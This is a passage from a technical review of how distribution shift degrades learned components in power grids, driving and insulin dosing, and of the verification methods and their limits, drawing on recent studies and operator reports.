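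The 31% applies only until the operator notices the change. After a day of forecasts that are 1,500 MW too low, the operator can add the difference by hand or hold more reserve. A total reserve of 3,300 MW would restore the original 0.1%. The risk is therefore greatest in the first hours after the change, or when the change affects only a few hours a year. Real forecast errors also tend to persist from one hour to the next and to reach extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts.

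A shortfall here means that the reserve has run out, which is a hazard but not yet a blackout. The operator can still import electricity, pay customers to use less or, as a last resort, disconnect some of them in a controlled way.

Researchers have started to treat underestimates and overestimates of demand differently in their tests. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) reports how much extra capacity would cover 99.5% of a model's under-forecasts. It also reports how often the model forecasts too high, because otherwise a model could score well by always overestimating demand.

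### Extreme weather

Most published accuracy figures for load forecasts are averages over all hours, which can hide larger errors in the few hours when a grid is under strain. *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier work on local networks, where electric cars and heat pumps are producing sharper peaks. In *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026), one neural network forecasting load in Texas had an average error of 2.20% over a test period in 2024 and 2025, but 4.30% on the 142 events that a statistical filter had flagged as extreme.

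A difference of that size can have little effect on an average. If one hour in twelve had an error of 4.3% and the others had 2.0%, the average error would be about 2.2%.

The label "extreme" also covers a wide range of severity. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a cold snap as at least three consecutive days with minimum temperatures in the lowest 5% for the month. Under this definition and the matching one for heatwaves, 6% to 10% of the test hours count as extreme. During the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, temperatures fell about 8 °C below the cold-snap threshold. Good results on dozens of ordinary cold snaps may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would handle a storm like that.

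Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, address the shortage of examples with a model that gives most weight to the past episodes most relevant to the present one. This should help if something comparable has happened before, but even the most relevant episode may be a poor guide to an event unlike any on record.

*R²Energy* (2026), a benchmark for wind and solar forecasting, found that every model tested predicted solar output better during heatwaves than in normal conditions, plausibly because the sky is usually clear. An alarm based only on unusual temperatures would therefore go off on some of the days when solar output is easiest to predict. In storms, networks that predicted one time step after another, taking in the weather forecast at each step, held up better than some that predicted the whole period at once.

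Several kinds of forecast error combined during the cold spell of January 2026. On 22 January, PJM forecast a peak of 147 GW for the morning of the 27th, above its winter record of 144 GW. The forecast mattered immediately because the way gas is traded over weekends meant PJM had to commit gas-fired power stations by 9 a.m. on the 23rd for the whole period up to the morning of the 27th. Demand did not peak until the 29th, at about 140 GW.

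PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) attributes the error mainly to wind-adjusted temperatures on the 27th, which were about 6 °F (3 °C) warmer than forecast, and to schools and government offices staying closed longer than usual. *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, repeats this explanation and notes that demand still reached two of the ten highest winter peaks on record.

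The first reason, a wrong temperature input, has little to do with distribution shift, because even a model that perfectly captured how customers respond to cold would have forecast too much demand. The closures are closer to a concept shift, since demand was lower than usual for that temperature. PJM has to publish its day-ahead forecast by 1 p.m., but schools tend to announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. PJM adds that remote work has made closures more common, so a correction based on older snowstorms may be too small.

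Demand in Texas was also below the forecast during the same storm. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) attributes this to closures and to cloud cover, which kept parts of the state slightly warmer than expected. Both operators had enough generation throughout. Both forecasts were too high, which is the safer error, so they are weak evidence of how either grid would cope with a forecast several gigawatts too low.

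### Data centres and other new demand

The growth of data centres changes the relationship between weather and demand. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) describes Dominion Energy's system in Virginia, where data centres use about 5 GW, or 15% to 20% of demand. Outside the summer, their consumption depends relatively little on temperature. A model fitted before they arrived would forecast too little demand on a typical spring day. It might also get the rise in demand during cold weather wrong, if it had learned to scale the whole load with temperature.

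Retraining a load model on recent data accounts for data centres that are already running but does little to predict demand from those that will open next year. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, report that US utilities expect peak demand to grow by 166 GW, or about 20%, by 2030, with data centres accounting for roughly 55% of the increase. They note that many of the new facilities lack historical data. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) adds that the growth depends on chip supply, competition between AI companies and government policy, which conventional load models do not take as inputs. Developers may also apply to connect the same project in several places, so planners can count it more than once.

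PJM's forecasts have so far erred in both directions. For the July 2025 peak, its planners expected data centres and similar large customers in the Dominion zone to use 4,970 MW, but those customers used 5,563 MW, according to PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026). The 593 MW difference is 12% of the forecast and about one standard deviation in the invented example above. In the American Electric Power zone, the forecast was 2% too high. PJM has also lowered its forecast of summer 2027 peak demand from about 164 to 160 GW, as Bloomberg reported in *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* (2026).

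These planning forecasts show how fast the load is moving away from the data used to train short-term forecasters. They do not test learned components, because they look months or years ahead and rely on information from utilities. A short-term model that receives yesterday's load will adjust to a new data centre within days, but it cannot anticipate the day the data centre starts up or the hour when a large customer cuts its demand because the price has risen. ERCOT's forecasting tool for large flexible customers addresses part of this problem.

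Rooftop solar panels raise a related problem, because much of their output never passes through a grid operator's meters and the operator sees only the remaining demand, or net load. A forecaster that receives only the net load can't easily tell whether a drop at noon comes from sunshine or a factory closure. The evening forecast depends on the cause, because net load rises again when the panels stop producing but remains lower if the factory has shut. In 2025 ERCOT listed a potential use of machine learning to detect small generators and batteries from drops in substation load when prices rise.

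### Approximating power flow when the network changes

A forecast gives the total demand, but the operator also has to know whether the network can carry it. A power-flow calculation starts with the power that each point in the network, called a node or bus, supplies or consumes, and with the layout and electrical properties of the lines. It gives the voltage at every node, which determines the flow on every line. Operators repeat the calculation for many hypothetical cases, such as the loss of any one line, to check that no other line would overload.

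The answer has to obey Kirchhoff's two laws. By the current law, whatever flows into a node must also flow out of it. By the voltage law, the voltage differences around any closed loop add up to zero. For a node i, the voltages determine the net power S_i that the node feeds into the network:

S_i = V_i · (Σ_j Y_ij V_j)*

V_i is the voltage at node i, written as a complex number because alternating current has a size and a timing. The Y_ij describe the lines, and the asterisk means complex conjugate. If the computed S_i differs from the power actually supplied or consumed at the node, the solution violates the current law.

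Conventional software improves an initial guess until the mismatch in the equation is tiny. A neural network trained on solved cases gives its answer in one pass, which is much faster, but nothing forces that answer to satisfy the equation. Small errors in the voltages can also become large errors in the flows. The real power on a line is roughly the difference between the voltage angles at its two ends divided by the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. For example, a line with a reactance of 0.05, in the relative units engineers use, and an angle difference of 0.02 radians carries 0.4 units of power. If the neural network's output for one angle is off by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, the predicted flow is off by 0.2 units, or half the true value.

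*Beyond Accuracy* (Liu, Stiasny and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, tested eight neural networks on a standard 14-bus test grid. The researchers created 50 layouts by progressively changing which nodes the lines connect, and also varied the loads. They measured voltage errors and checked how many predictions were physically feasible.

A prediction counted as practically feasible if it met four conditions. Every voltage had to be between 0.85 and 1.15 times its nominal value. The typical power mismatch at the load nodes could be at most 2.0 times the typical load. The typical error in line flows could be at most as large as the typical flow or load, whichever was greater. The voltage differences around each loop had to add up to almost zero. A "relaxed" standard raised the mismatch limit from 2.0 to 8.0 and the line-flow limit from 1.0 to 3.0.

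These limits are very loose. If each node had a load of 10 MW, predicted voltages that implied 30 MW at every node could still pass the second condition. The loop condition does not rule out any predictions, because differences computed from a single set of node voltages always sum to zero around a loop, even when the voltages are wrong.

The table shows the range across the eight networks, in per cent of predictions:

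| Training data | Test data | Practically feasible | Feasible by the relaxed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | All 50 layouts, usual loads | 9.6–21.8 | 56.4–87.0 |
| All 50 layouts | All 50 layouts, usual loads | 5.7–19.3 | Up to 94.9 |
| Original layout | All 50 layouts, changed loads | 0.0–5.9 | 41.4–61.8 |
| Original layout | The 20 most altered layouts, changed loads | 0.0 | 4.9–42.2 |

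With both kinds of change, no network made a single practically feasible prediction. But fewer than a fifth of predictions were feasible even in the second row, where the training and test data came from the same mixture of layouts and so no shift had occurred. The networks were already unreliable, and distribution shift made them worse. They were also small, and Liu and colleagues note that the same number of training rounds may have been too few for the mixed layouts. Larger or better-trained networks might do much better on familiar layouts, but the study does not show how they would do on unfamiliar ones.

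A neural network may also be used on a different grid from the one it was trained on. Solving enough training cases for a large grid takes a lot of computation, so it would be convenient to train on small grids and apply the result to large ones. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this approach with three networks that represent the grid as a graph of nodes and lines. It trained them on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses, then tested them on a 500-bus grid and scored them by the average power mismatch per bus.

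Training the networks to minimise this mismatch directly, instead of imitating a conventional solver's answers, clearly helped two of the three. The third, CANOS-PF, was already trained with a penalty for violating the physical equations and did not benefit. Training on all three small grids worked about as well as training on the 118-bus grid alone, so variety among small grids did not make up for the missing large one.

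The biggest gain came from multiplying each line's electrical properties by a random factor during training, which exposed the neural networks to a wider range of values. This reduced CANOS-PF's mismatch on the 500-bus grid by 54.6% when it was trained on the 118-bus grid, and by 41.6% when it was trained on all three small grids. A neural network that ignores line properties did not improve significantly, as one would expect. Randomly removing extra lines and generators gave inconsistent results, perhaps because some of the resulting grids could not have worked.

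None of these steps made the network perform as well as one trained on the 500-bus grid itself. The 54.6% is the best result among several combinations of network and training data, and it comes from a single target grid. Real transmission systems can have thousands or tens of thousands of buses.

Software can check a power-flow prediction immediately, whereas the error in a load forecast cannot be measured until the forecast hour arrives. Substituting the predicted voltages into the equation above takes far less computation than solving it, and a large mismatch reveals a bad prediction before anybody acts on it. Liu and colleagues suggest running such a check and using a conventional solver whenever a prediction fails. However, the check requires an accurate record of the network. If the operator's database shows an open switch as closed, a prediction can satisfy the equations for the recorded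 network and still be wrong for the actual one.

### From a wrong output to an outage

None of these operators or researchers describes an outage that a learned component helped cause, though this doesn't prove that none has occurred. The public accounts of the 2026 storm discuss total forecast error without breaking it down by piece of software, so a learned component's part in a near miss could easily go unrecorded.

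The outages that did occur had more familiar causes. In Texas, ice on power lines and falling trees caused some local outages, but the statewide grid never reached an emergency alert. In PJM's area, about 24 GW of generating capacity was out of service during the late-January cold. That was more than three times the difference between the forecast peak of 147 GW and the actual peak. PJM still met demand, kept its reserves and sold emergency power to its neighbours.

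Grid operators size reserve margins mainly to cover equipment failures and fuel shortages, but the margins also protect against bad forecasts. They protect less well when the same event causes both a supply failure and a forecast error. Severe cold, for example, can push demand above anything in the forecasting model's training data while freezing equipment at the reserve power stations.

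## Shift caused by the control loop itself or by a different physical system

A learned controller changes its own inputs through the control loop, whereas fog, lockdowns and new data centres change a component's inputs from outside. If the controller steers a vehicle slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the road from that position. A load forecaster has much less of this feedback, since most customers use the same amount of electricity whatever the forecast was.

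A controller can also face new conditions when engineers connect it to a different plant (the physical system it controls), such as a heavier vehicle or another patient's body.

### How small mistakes compound

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert at work and train a controller to choose the expert's action in each recorded state. The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. A good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so there are few examples of steering away from it. A controller that drifts there by mistake is in an unfamiliar state, where it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

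Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the controller's average probability of departing from the expert's action in states the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean a step spent off the road. The expected total cost J of the learned controller π and that of the expert π* then satisfy

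J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound on the extra cost is 10. If each mistake cost 1 and had no effect on later steps, the extra cost would be Tε = 0.1.

A simple example reaches the bound. Because ε is an average over 100 steps, a controller could have a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and make none later in the expert's states. If that first mistake puts the car in a state from which every later action is wrong, all 100 steps cost 1, and the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the 10% chance were instead spread evenly over the 100 steps, the expected cost would be about 5. The bound is a worst case, and a controller that recovers after a mistake has a much lower expected cost.

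*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved a bound that grows in proportion to T rather than T², even when the expert gives no further help. The bound holds if the expert is deterministic, the controller uses the same network at every step, and the network is trained with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability.

That result is useful only if the controller can match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is feasible when there are few actions to choose from. A learned steering angle will almost always differ slightly from the expert's, so nearly every step counts as a mistake, ε is close to 1, and the bound T²ε exceeds the greatest possible cost.

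Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in this case can grow exponentially with T, even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance die away by themselves. Their proof covers smooth, deterministic controllers trained only on recordings, and it uses specially constructed systems. Recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states avoid the problem. In simulation, controllers that committed to several actions at a time also had much smaller errors.

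Leading driving models still have trouble recovering from small errors. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images directly into a planned path, using 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators. On a standard test that starts each plan from a frame of a human's drive, four of the models planned 86–95% of turns successfully. When the same models drove the car themselves, they completed 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator.

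Inside junctions, one model's planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human driver's path in 2–3% of frames when the model planned from the human's positions. The figure was 12% when the model planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

Even small heading errors could make the models fail turns. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. This happened only when the car was rotated in one direction, which differed between models. In a second experiment, correcting each plan by the car's heading error, typically less than 2°, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, compared with 3 when the direction of the correction was random. On straight roads, most of the models steered back after drifting, so a mistake need not compound if the controller has learned to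 correct it.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

The standard remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). Engineers train a controller on the expert's recordings. They then let the controller drive, ask the expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached, add the labeled states to the training data and retrain on all of it. They repeat this for several rounds and keep the controller that performs best in validation.

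If a controller has error rate ε in the states it reaches itself, its cost satisfies a different bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. With u = 3 and the earlier numbers, the extra cost is at most 0.3. On a mountain road without a guard rail, one wrong action may be impossible to undo. In that case u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

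Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game with a track floating in space. A controller trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off, no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the controller no longer fell off.

That is about 15,000 labels for one track in a simple game. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), human experts have difficulty giving useful corrections because constant switching between their actions and the controller's makes the system oscillate. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) also lists manual labelling as a limit on how far the method can scale.

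The learner has to drive while it still makes mistakes, which is dangerous on a road. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) restricts data collection to controllers that have passed a mathematical stability check. Its test vehicle was a small-scale car on an indoor track.

Driving researchers therefore often run DAgger in a simulator, with a program as the expert. The program can read every object's true position, so it may brake for a pedestrian whom a van hides from the learner's camera. The label is correct, but nothing in the learner's image explains it. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) limits the expert's field of view to match the learner's. It also times the expert's takeovers so that the learner meets dangerous situations while there is still time to escape. On a benchmark of unfamiliar scenarios,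 the success rate rose from 55% to 63%.

Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to an open-source lane-keeping model that was not designed for turns at junctions. In one simulator, the model initially passed 19% of turns, then 51% after training on human driving logs and 76% after a further stage that included DAgger. Without the labels for states the model itself had reached, the final rate was 9 points lower in that simulator and 14 and 15 points lower in two simulators not used for training. Collecting the data took about 28 GPU-hours, and training took one.

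Deliberately pushing the car off its line was a poor substitute. A model given extra training on such pushes recovered from 23 of 27, while a model trained equally long without them recovered from 14. But the first model completed no more turns when it drove undisturbed, and in one simulator it completed clearly fewer.

### Road users who react to the vehicle

A vehicle's behaviour also affects what other people do. Suppose engineers record traffic around an automated car and find that its predictions of other drivers' positions are within 1.5 metres 90% of the time. They program the car to keep an extra 1.5 metres away from each predicted position. Other drivers now meet a more cautious car, and some may cut in where they used to wait. The engineers measured the 90% accuracy while drivers were reacting to the car's old behaviour, so it may no longer hold.

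*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The car's plan depends on the margin, the pedestrian's behaviour depends on the plan, and the right margin depends on the pedestrian's behaviour.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) addresses the problem by repeating the calibration. The car drives with its current margin while the researchers record how the other vehicles move. They use conformal prediction to calculate a new margin from the prediction errors in these recordings, then move the current margin most of the way towards it. They repeat this until the margin almost stops changing.

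They are looking for a fixed point. This is a margin that leads the other vehicles to behave in such a way that the calculation returns the same margin. The process is certain to converge to a single fixed point if

L_MPC · L_CP < 1

L_MPC limits how much the traffic's behaviour changes for a given change in the margin, and L_CP limits how much the calculated margin changes for a given change in behaviour. If their product is 0.5, a margin that starts 1 metre from the fixed point is at most 0.5 metres away after one round and 0.25 metres after two, ignoring sampling error and the smoothing step. If the product is above 1, the margin may keep oscillating or move further from the fixed point. To check that the product is below 1 on a real road, engineers would have to know how strongly drivers react.

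Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated cars crossing each other's paths. A "miss" means a car's true position fell outside the margin around its predicted position. A run succeeded if the car reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision.

| Set-up | Margin | Misses | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, target of at most 15% misses | None | – | 43.0% | 57.0% |
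| | Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three cars, target of at most 10% misses | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| | Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| | Recalibrated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| | Recalibrated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

A single calibration gave a margin that was much too wide with two cars, where some runs ended in deadlock, and much too narrow with three cars, all of which used margins. Engineers would therefore have trouble predicting which way to adjust such a margin. Even with a miss rate of 40.4%, only 2.3% of runs had a collision, because a wrong prediction creates a hazard only if the cars' paths come close together.

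Recalibration without retraining slightly exceeded the 10% target with three cars. When the researchers continued past the stopping point, the margins began to change again, so this fixed point was unstable. A nearly settled margin is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it seems, since a few more rounds could move it away.

The safety guarantee also applies only at the fixed point, and the car has to drive among other road users before reaching it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead offer a guarantee that holds after every update. They start with a margin known to be safe, such as 2 metres, and set an upper limit on how much each change of plan can alter a pedestrian's path. They then widen the next margin to cover that change. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends this approach to teams of machines. Engineers need a reliable upper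 limit on people's reactions to use the method, and a very cautious limit would leave the margins wide.

### The same controller on a different body

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies, or rules for choosing actions, to recommend insulin doses and meals from glucose readings, recent insulin and meal history. They trained the policies on one simulated patient and tested them on others. They used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a policy by trial and error to earn a reward while keeping a separate measure of unsafe behavior below a limit.

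The experiments covered type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. For each of the nine combinations, a policy was trained on one simulated patient and then tested on nine others without further training. Training runs lasted one simulated day and test runs lasted seven.

The main measure was the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Seven of the algorithms achieved 83–89% on the training patients but only 74–78% on the unseen ones, a loss of 8 to 13 percentage points. A ten-point loss means 2.4 more hours a day outside that range. A risk index that penalises low glucose most heavily rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. All seven algorithms met the researchers' example limits (over 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5) on the training patients but missed both limits on the unseen ones.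 The eighth algorithm, PCPO, controlled glucose badly in both groups, with 37% and 39% of time in range.

The policies could not observe a patient's insulin sensitivity. Two patients with the same readings may therefore need different doses, which is concept shift relative to the policy's inputs. A braking controller that cannot measure its vehicle's load has a similar problem, because the right braking force for an empty van is too weak for a full one.

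Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which checks the policy's preferred actions before the patient receives a recommendation. A learned model forecasts glucose for up to two hours after each action and adjusts its forecasts to the patient's recent data. The shield makes an action less likely if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates regardless of the forecast.

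The table gives time in range with the shield for four of the algorithms, and the change from the unshielded policy in percentage points.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5% (+4.7) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |
| PPO-Lag | 85.6% (+8.1) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |
| CUP | 73.3% (−0.2) | 80.2% (+4.2) | 84.5% (+3.7) |
| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.1) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 45.1% (+2.9) |

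The shield helped most when the policy was already reasonable. It can only shift probability between the actions a policy proposes, so it could not make up for PCPO's poor policy. Among type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose for all eight algorithms, but glucose fluctuated more for three of them. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often made things worse. It corrected high glucose so aggressively that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, which pushed it up again.

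The researchers prove that an action the shield permits keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL with a stated probability, provided the forecast is no more than 10 mg/dL too high. The guarantee is weaker in practice because the shield only discourages actions that fail the check, so the policy can still choose them, and the forecast check is off between 60 and 80 mg/dL to prevent overreaction. The forecasting model is also learned, and an unannounced meal or acute stress can make its forecasts wrong. A shield can also go out of date when engineers change the system around it.

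### From simulators to patients and roads

The diabetes simulator builds on a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted for computer trials. Kwon and colleagues doubled its carbohydrate absorption rates, reduced insulin sensitivity by a fifth to make type 1 diabetes harder to control, and added their own version of type 2 diabetes. The FDA's acceptance of the original model does not automatically cover these changes.

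The loss of 8 to 13 points may be larger than it would be in a real product, because a manufacturer would probably train on many simulated patients instead of one. The benefit of the shield may be smaller in real patients, because the shield was tested in the same simulator that its forecasting model learned from. Real bodies also differ in ways the simulator's equations leave out. The study is good evidence that meeting a safety limit on one patient does not ensure meeting it on another, but it does not give a rate of harm for real patients.

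The three driving simulators give different results for the same models, although all of them reconstruct scenes from real drives. Gao and colleagues found that five models passed an average of 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used for training or reported results, and 36% in the other two. The model that did best in one simulator, passing 68% of turns, passed only 9% in another. Part of the difference comes from the software that turns a planned path into steering. When the researchers replaced it in one simulator, their own model passed half as many turns. None of the models drove a real car in these tests, so it is unclear which simulator's results, if any, are close to their performance on the road.

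The simulated road users are probably the least realistic part of Binny and Dixit's experiments. Every car used the same kind of planning software to avoid collisions. Human drivers may misjudge a gap, wave the automated car through or learn over several months that it always gives way. In the last case, their behaviour would keep changing after the margin had settled, and the engineers would have to recalibrate the margin.

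## Worst-case proofs and the assumptions they rest on

A test measures how a component performs on a sample of cases. Neural network verification aims to prove that the component behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and F the set of acceptable outputs, the property to prove is

f(x) ∈ F for every x in X

Such a proof has an advantage under distribution shift because it does not depend on how often each input occurs. It still holds if a rare input in X becomes common, but it does not cover inputs outside X.

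### How verification works

A typical network consists of units that each compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z), so each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. One verification method gives every unit an integer variable, 0 for off and 1 for on, and encodes the network as linear constraints. An optimisation program then searches for the input in X with the worst output. Its answer is exact, but each extra unit can double the number of on-off combinations, so large networks take too long.

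Bound propagation is faster. It starts from the range of each input and works out, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. These ranges can be too wide. Suppose an input x lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and a tiny network computes

y = max(0, x − 0.8) + max(0, 0.9 − x)

The first term is at most 0.2 and the second at most 0.3, so y is at most 0.5. But y never actually exceeds 0.3, because the two terms peak at opposite ends of the range. If the safety limit is 0.4, adding the two maximums fails to prove that y stays within it, even though it does. Splitting the range at 0.8 and bounding y separately on each part gives 0.3 both times, which proves that y stays below the limit.

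Current tools use tighter bounds than these plain ranges and make many such splits automatically. If a tool runs out of time, it reports "unknown", meaning it has found neither a proof nor a counterexample.

### Grid loads and camera images

For a network that takes the loads on a power grid as input, X is easy to write down as a list of ranges, such as 60 to 100 MW at one node and 12 to 20 MW at another. Each number has a physical meaning, so an engineer can judge whether the ranges are wide enough.

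A colour image of 1920 × 1080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, and nobody has a formula for the set of all images that show a pedestrian in fog. Researchers often take one real image instead and let every colour value change by a small amount, say up to 2 steps out of 255. The proof covers only faint noise on that image. Moving the camera sideways by one pixel changes the values along the edge of a dark coat by far more than 2 steps, and fog changes almost every value in the image.

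Another option is to define X by physical quantities, such as the distance to the pedestrian and the density of the fog, and let a simulator turn them into images. The description of X is then as short as a list of grid loads. But the proof covers only the simulator's images, so someone has to show that real images resemble them closely enough.

### Verified optimal power flow

AC optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that serve the load without breaking the limits on generators, voltages and lines. Conventional software solves it slowly. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to approximate the solution on test grids with 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses, then bounded how badly the networks' solutions could break the limits.

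They generated 55,000 load patterns per grid, with each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. X contains every combination of loads within those ranges. In the training data the loads tended to rise and fall together, so X also includes patterns that sampling would almost never produce, such as half the loads at their minimum and half at their maximum.

One design predicted the voltage at every bus, and simple algebra then gave the line currents and generator outputs. For each limit, the worst-case violation is

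ν = max over x in X of the amount by which the quantity exceeds its limit

Ordinary training penalises violations on the training examples. Giraud and colleagues also penalised an upper bound on ν, which they calculated by bound propagation during training and averaged over the grid's components. They started the penalty on voltages and currents after 50 of the 1,000 training rounds. They started the penalty on generator outputs later, after 300 rounds, because tighter voltage bounds also tighten the generator bounds.

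After training, they used a slower and more precise tool to narrow the bound. They used it to try to prove that the violation never exceeds a given value, lowering the value if the proof succeeded and raising it if the proof failed, until the value settled or time ran out. The table gives the results for generator output in per-unit terms, where 1 normally means 100 MW.

| Grid | Worst test case, ordinary training | Worst test case, with penalty | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, with penalty |
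|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The true worst case lies between the worst test case and the proven bound. A violation of 3,820 units would be nearly 30 times the total load of the 793-bus grid, so that figure mostly reflects how loose the bounds were. The penalty hardly changed the worst test cases and made some worse. Much of the improvement in the bound therefore probably comes from the penalty making the networks easier to analyse, which is still useful to an engineer who needs a proof.

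Giraud and colleagues describe all the operating limits as verified, but in most cases they proved only an upper bound on the violation, and that bound is above zero. For these voltage-predicting networks, they proved zero violation only for the line limits on the 57-bus grid. On the 793-bus grid, the bound for voltages fell from 53 to 0.35, which still allows voltages to go beyond the limit by 35% of nominal. Operators normally keep voltages within 5% to 10% of nominal, so a proof this weak would not justify using the network unchecked. Software can force generator settings back within their limits, but it cannot correct voltages and line flows this way because they follow from the physics.

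The verified limits also leave out the power balance at buses that have only loads. On the 793-bus grid, the predicted voltages matched the active power demand at individual loads to 84.9% on average, down from 89.5% without the penalty. The proof therefore bounds violations in a predicted state that does not fully meet demand.

A second design predicted only the generator settings and used a conventional power-flow solver to calculate the rest. This guarantees the power balance whenever the solver finds a solution, but the verification tools could not trace bounds through the solver, so the proof does not cover line flows. The speed-up over conventional optimisation was also smaller, at 40 to 140 times, compared with 6,780 to 60,397 times for the design that predicts voltages.

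### Searching for a worst case

An optimiser can also look for bad inputs without proving that it has found the worst one. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) did this for neural networks that choose which power lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. They let each load vary by 25% either way, along with the fire risk. They assumed that the operator would then adjust the generators as well as possible, and searched for the inputs that still left the most demand unserved.

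Across 12 networks on grids of 14, 24 and 118 buses, the search found 1.1 to 3.6 times as much unserved demand as the worst of 100 random samples. On the 14-bus grid, the bad case combined high active power, which does useful work, with low reactive power, which mainly supports the voltage. This surprised the researchers because load shedding usually occurs with high reactive demand, so a tester choosing difficult cases by hand might well have missed this case.

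The search gives a lower bound on the worst case, whereas Giraud and colleagues calculated an upper bound. A lower bound can show that a network is dangerous, but a low value does not show that it is safe, because the search may have missed a worse input.

### When the load or layout leaves the verified set

Suppose a cold spell pushes one load to 103% of its nominal value, or rooftop solar panels reduce another to 40%. Both values are outside the X that Giraud and colleagues used, and the network's output may be fine or badly wrong. Software can easily detect this by comparing each load with its range, which means checking 503 loads on the 793-bus grid.

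A change in layout is harder to handle because the layout is not an input to the network. The line connections enter the proof as fixed numbers in the equations that turn voltages into flows. When an operator opens a line, those numbers change, and the proof no longer applies, however wide the range of loads it covers. Engineers would have to repeat the verification for each layout they expect, and probably retrain the network for many of them, because networks performed badly on altered layouts in the Delft experiments.

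### Reachability and safety filters

A controller acts repeatedly, so a safety proof must cover a sequence of outputs. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and uses a model of the system to calculate a set that must contain the state after one step, then after two, and so on. The proof succeeds if none of these sets includes an unsafe state.

Take a car whose distance from the lane centre, e, shrinks by a fifth at each step except for a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind:

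e_{k+1} = 0.8 · e_k + w_k

If e starts within 0.5 metres and w is never more than 0.05 metres, the possible range shrinks to 0.45 metres, then 0.41, and approaches 0.25. If gusts can push w to 0.15 metres, the range grows to 0.55 metres after one step and approaches 0.75, so the car may leave a half-metre corridor. If the controller is a neural network, the analysis must also bound the network's output at every step. Small overestimates then build up, and the calculated set can become much larger than the set of states the car can reach.

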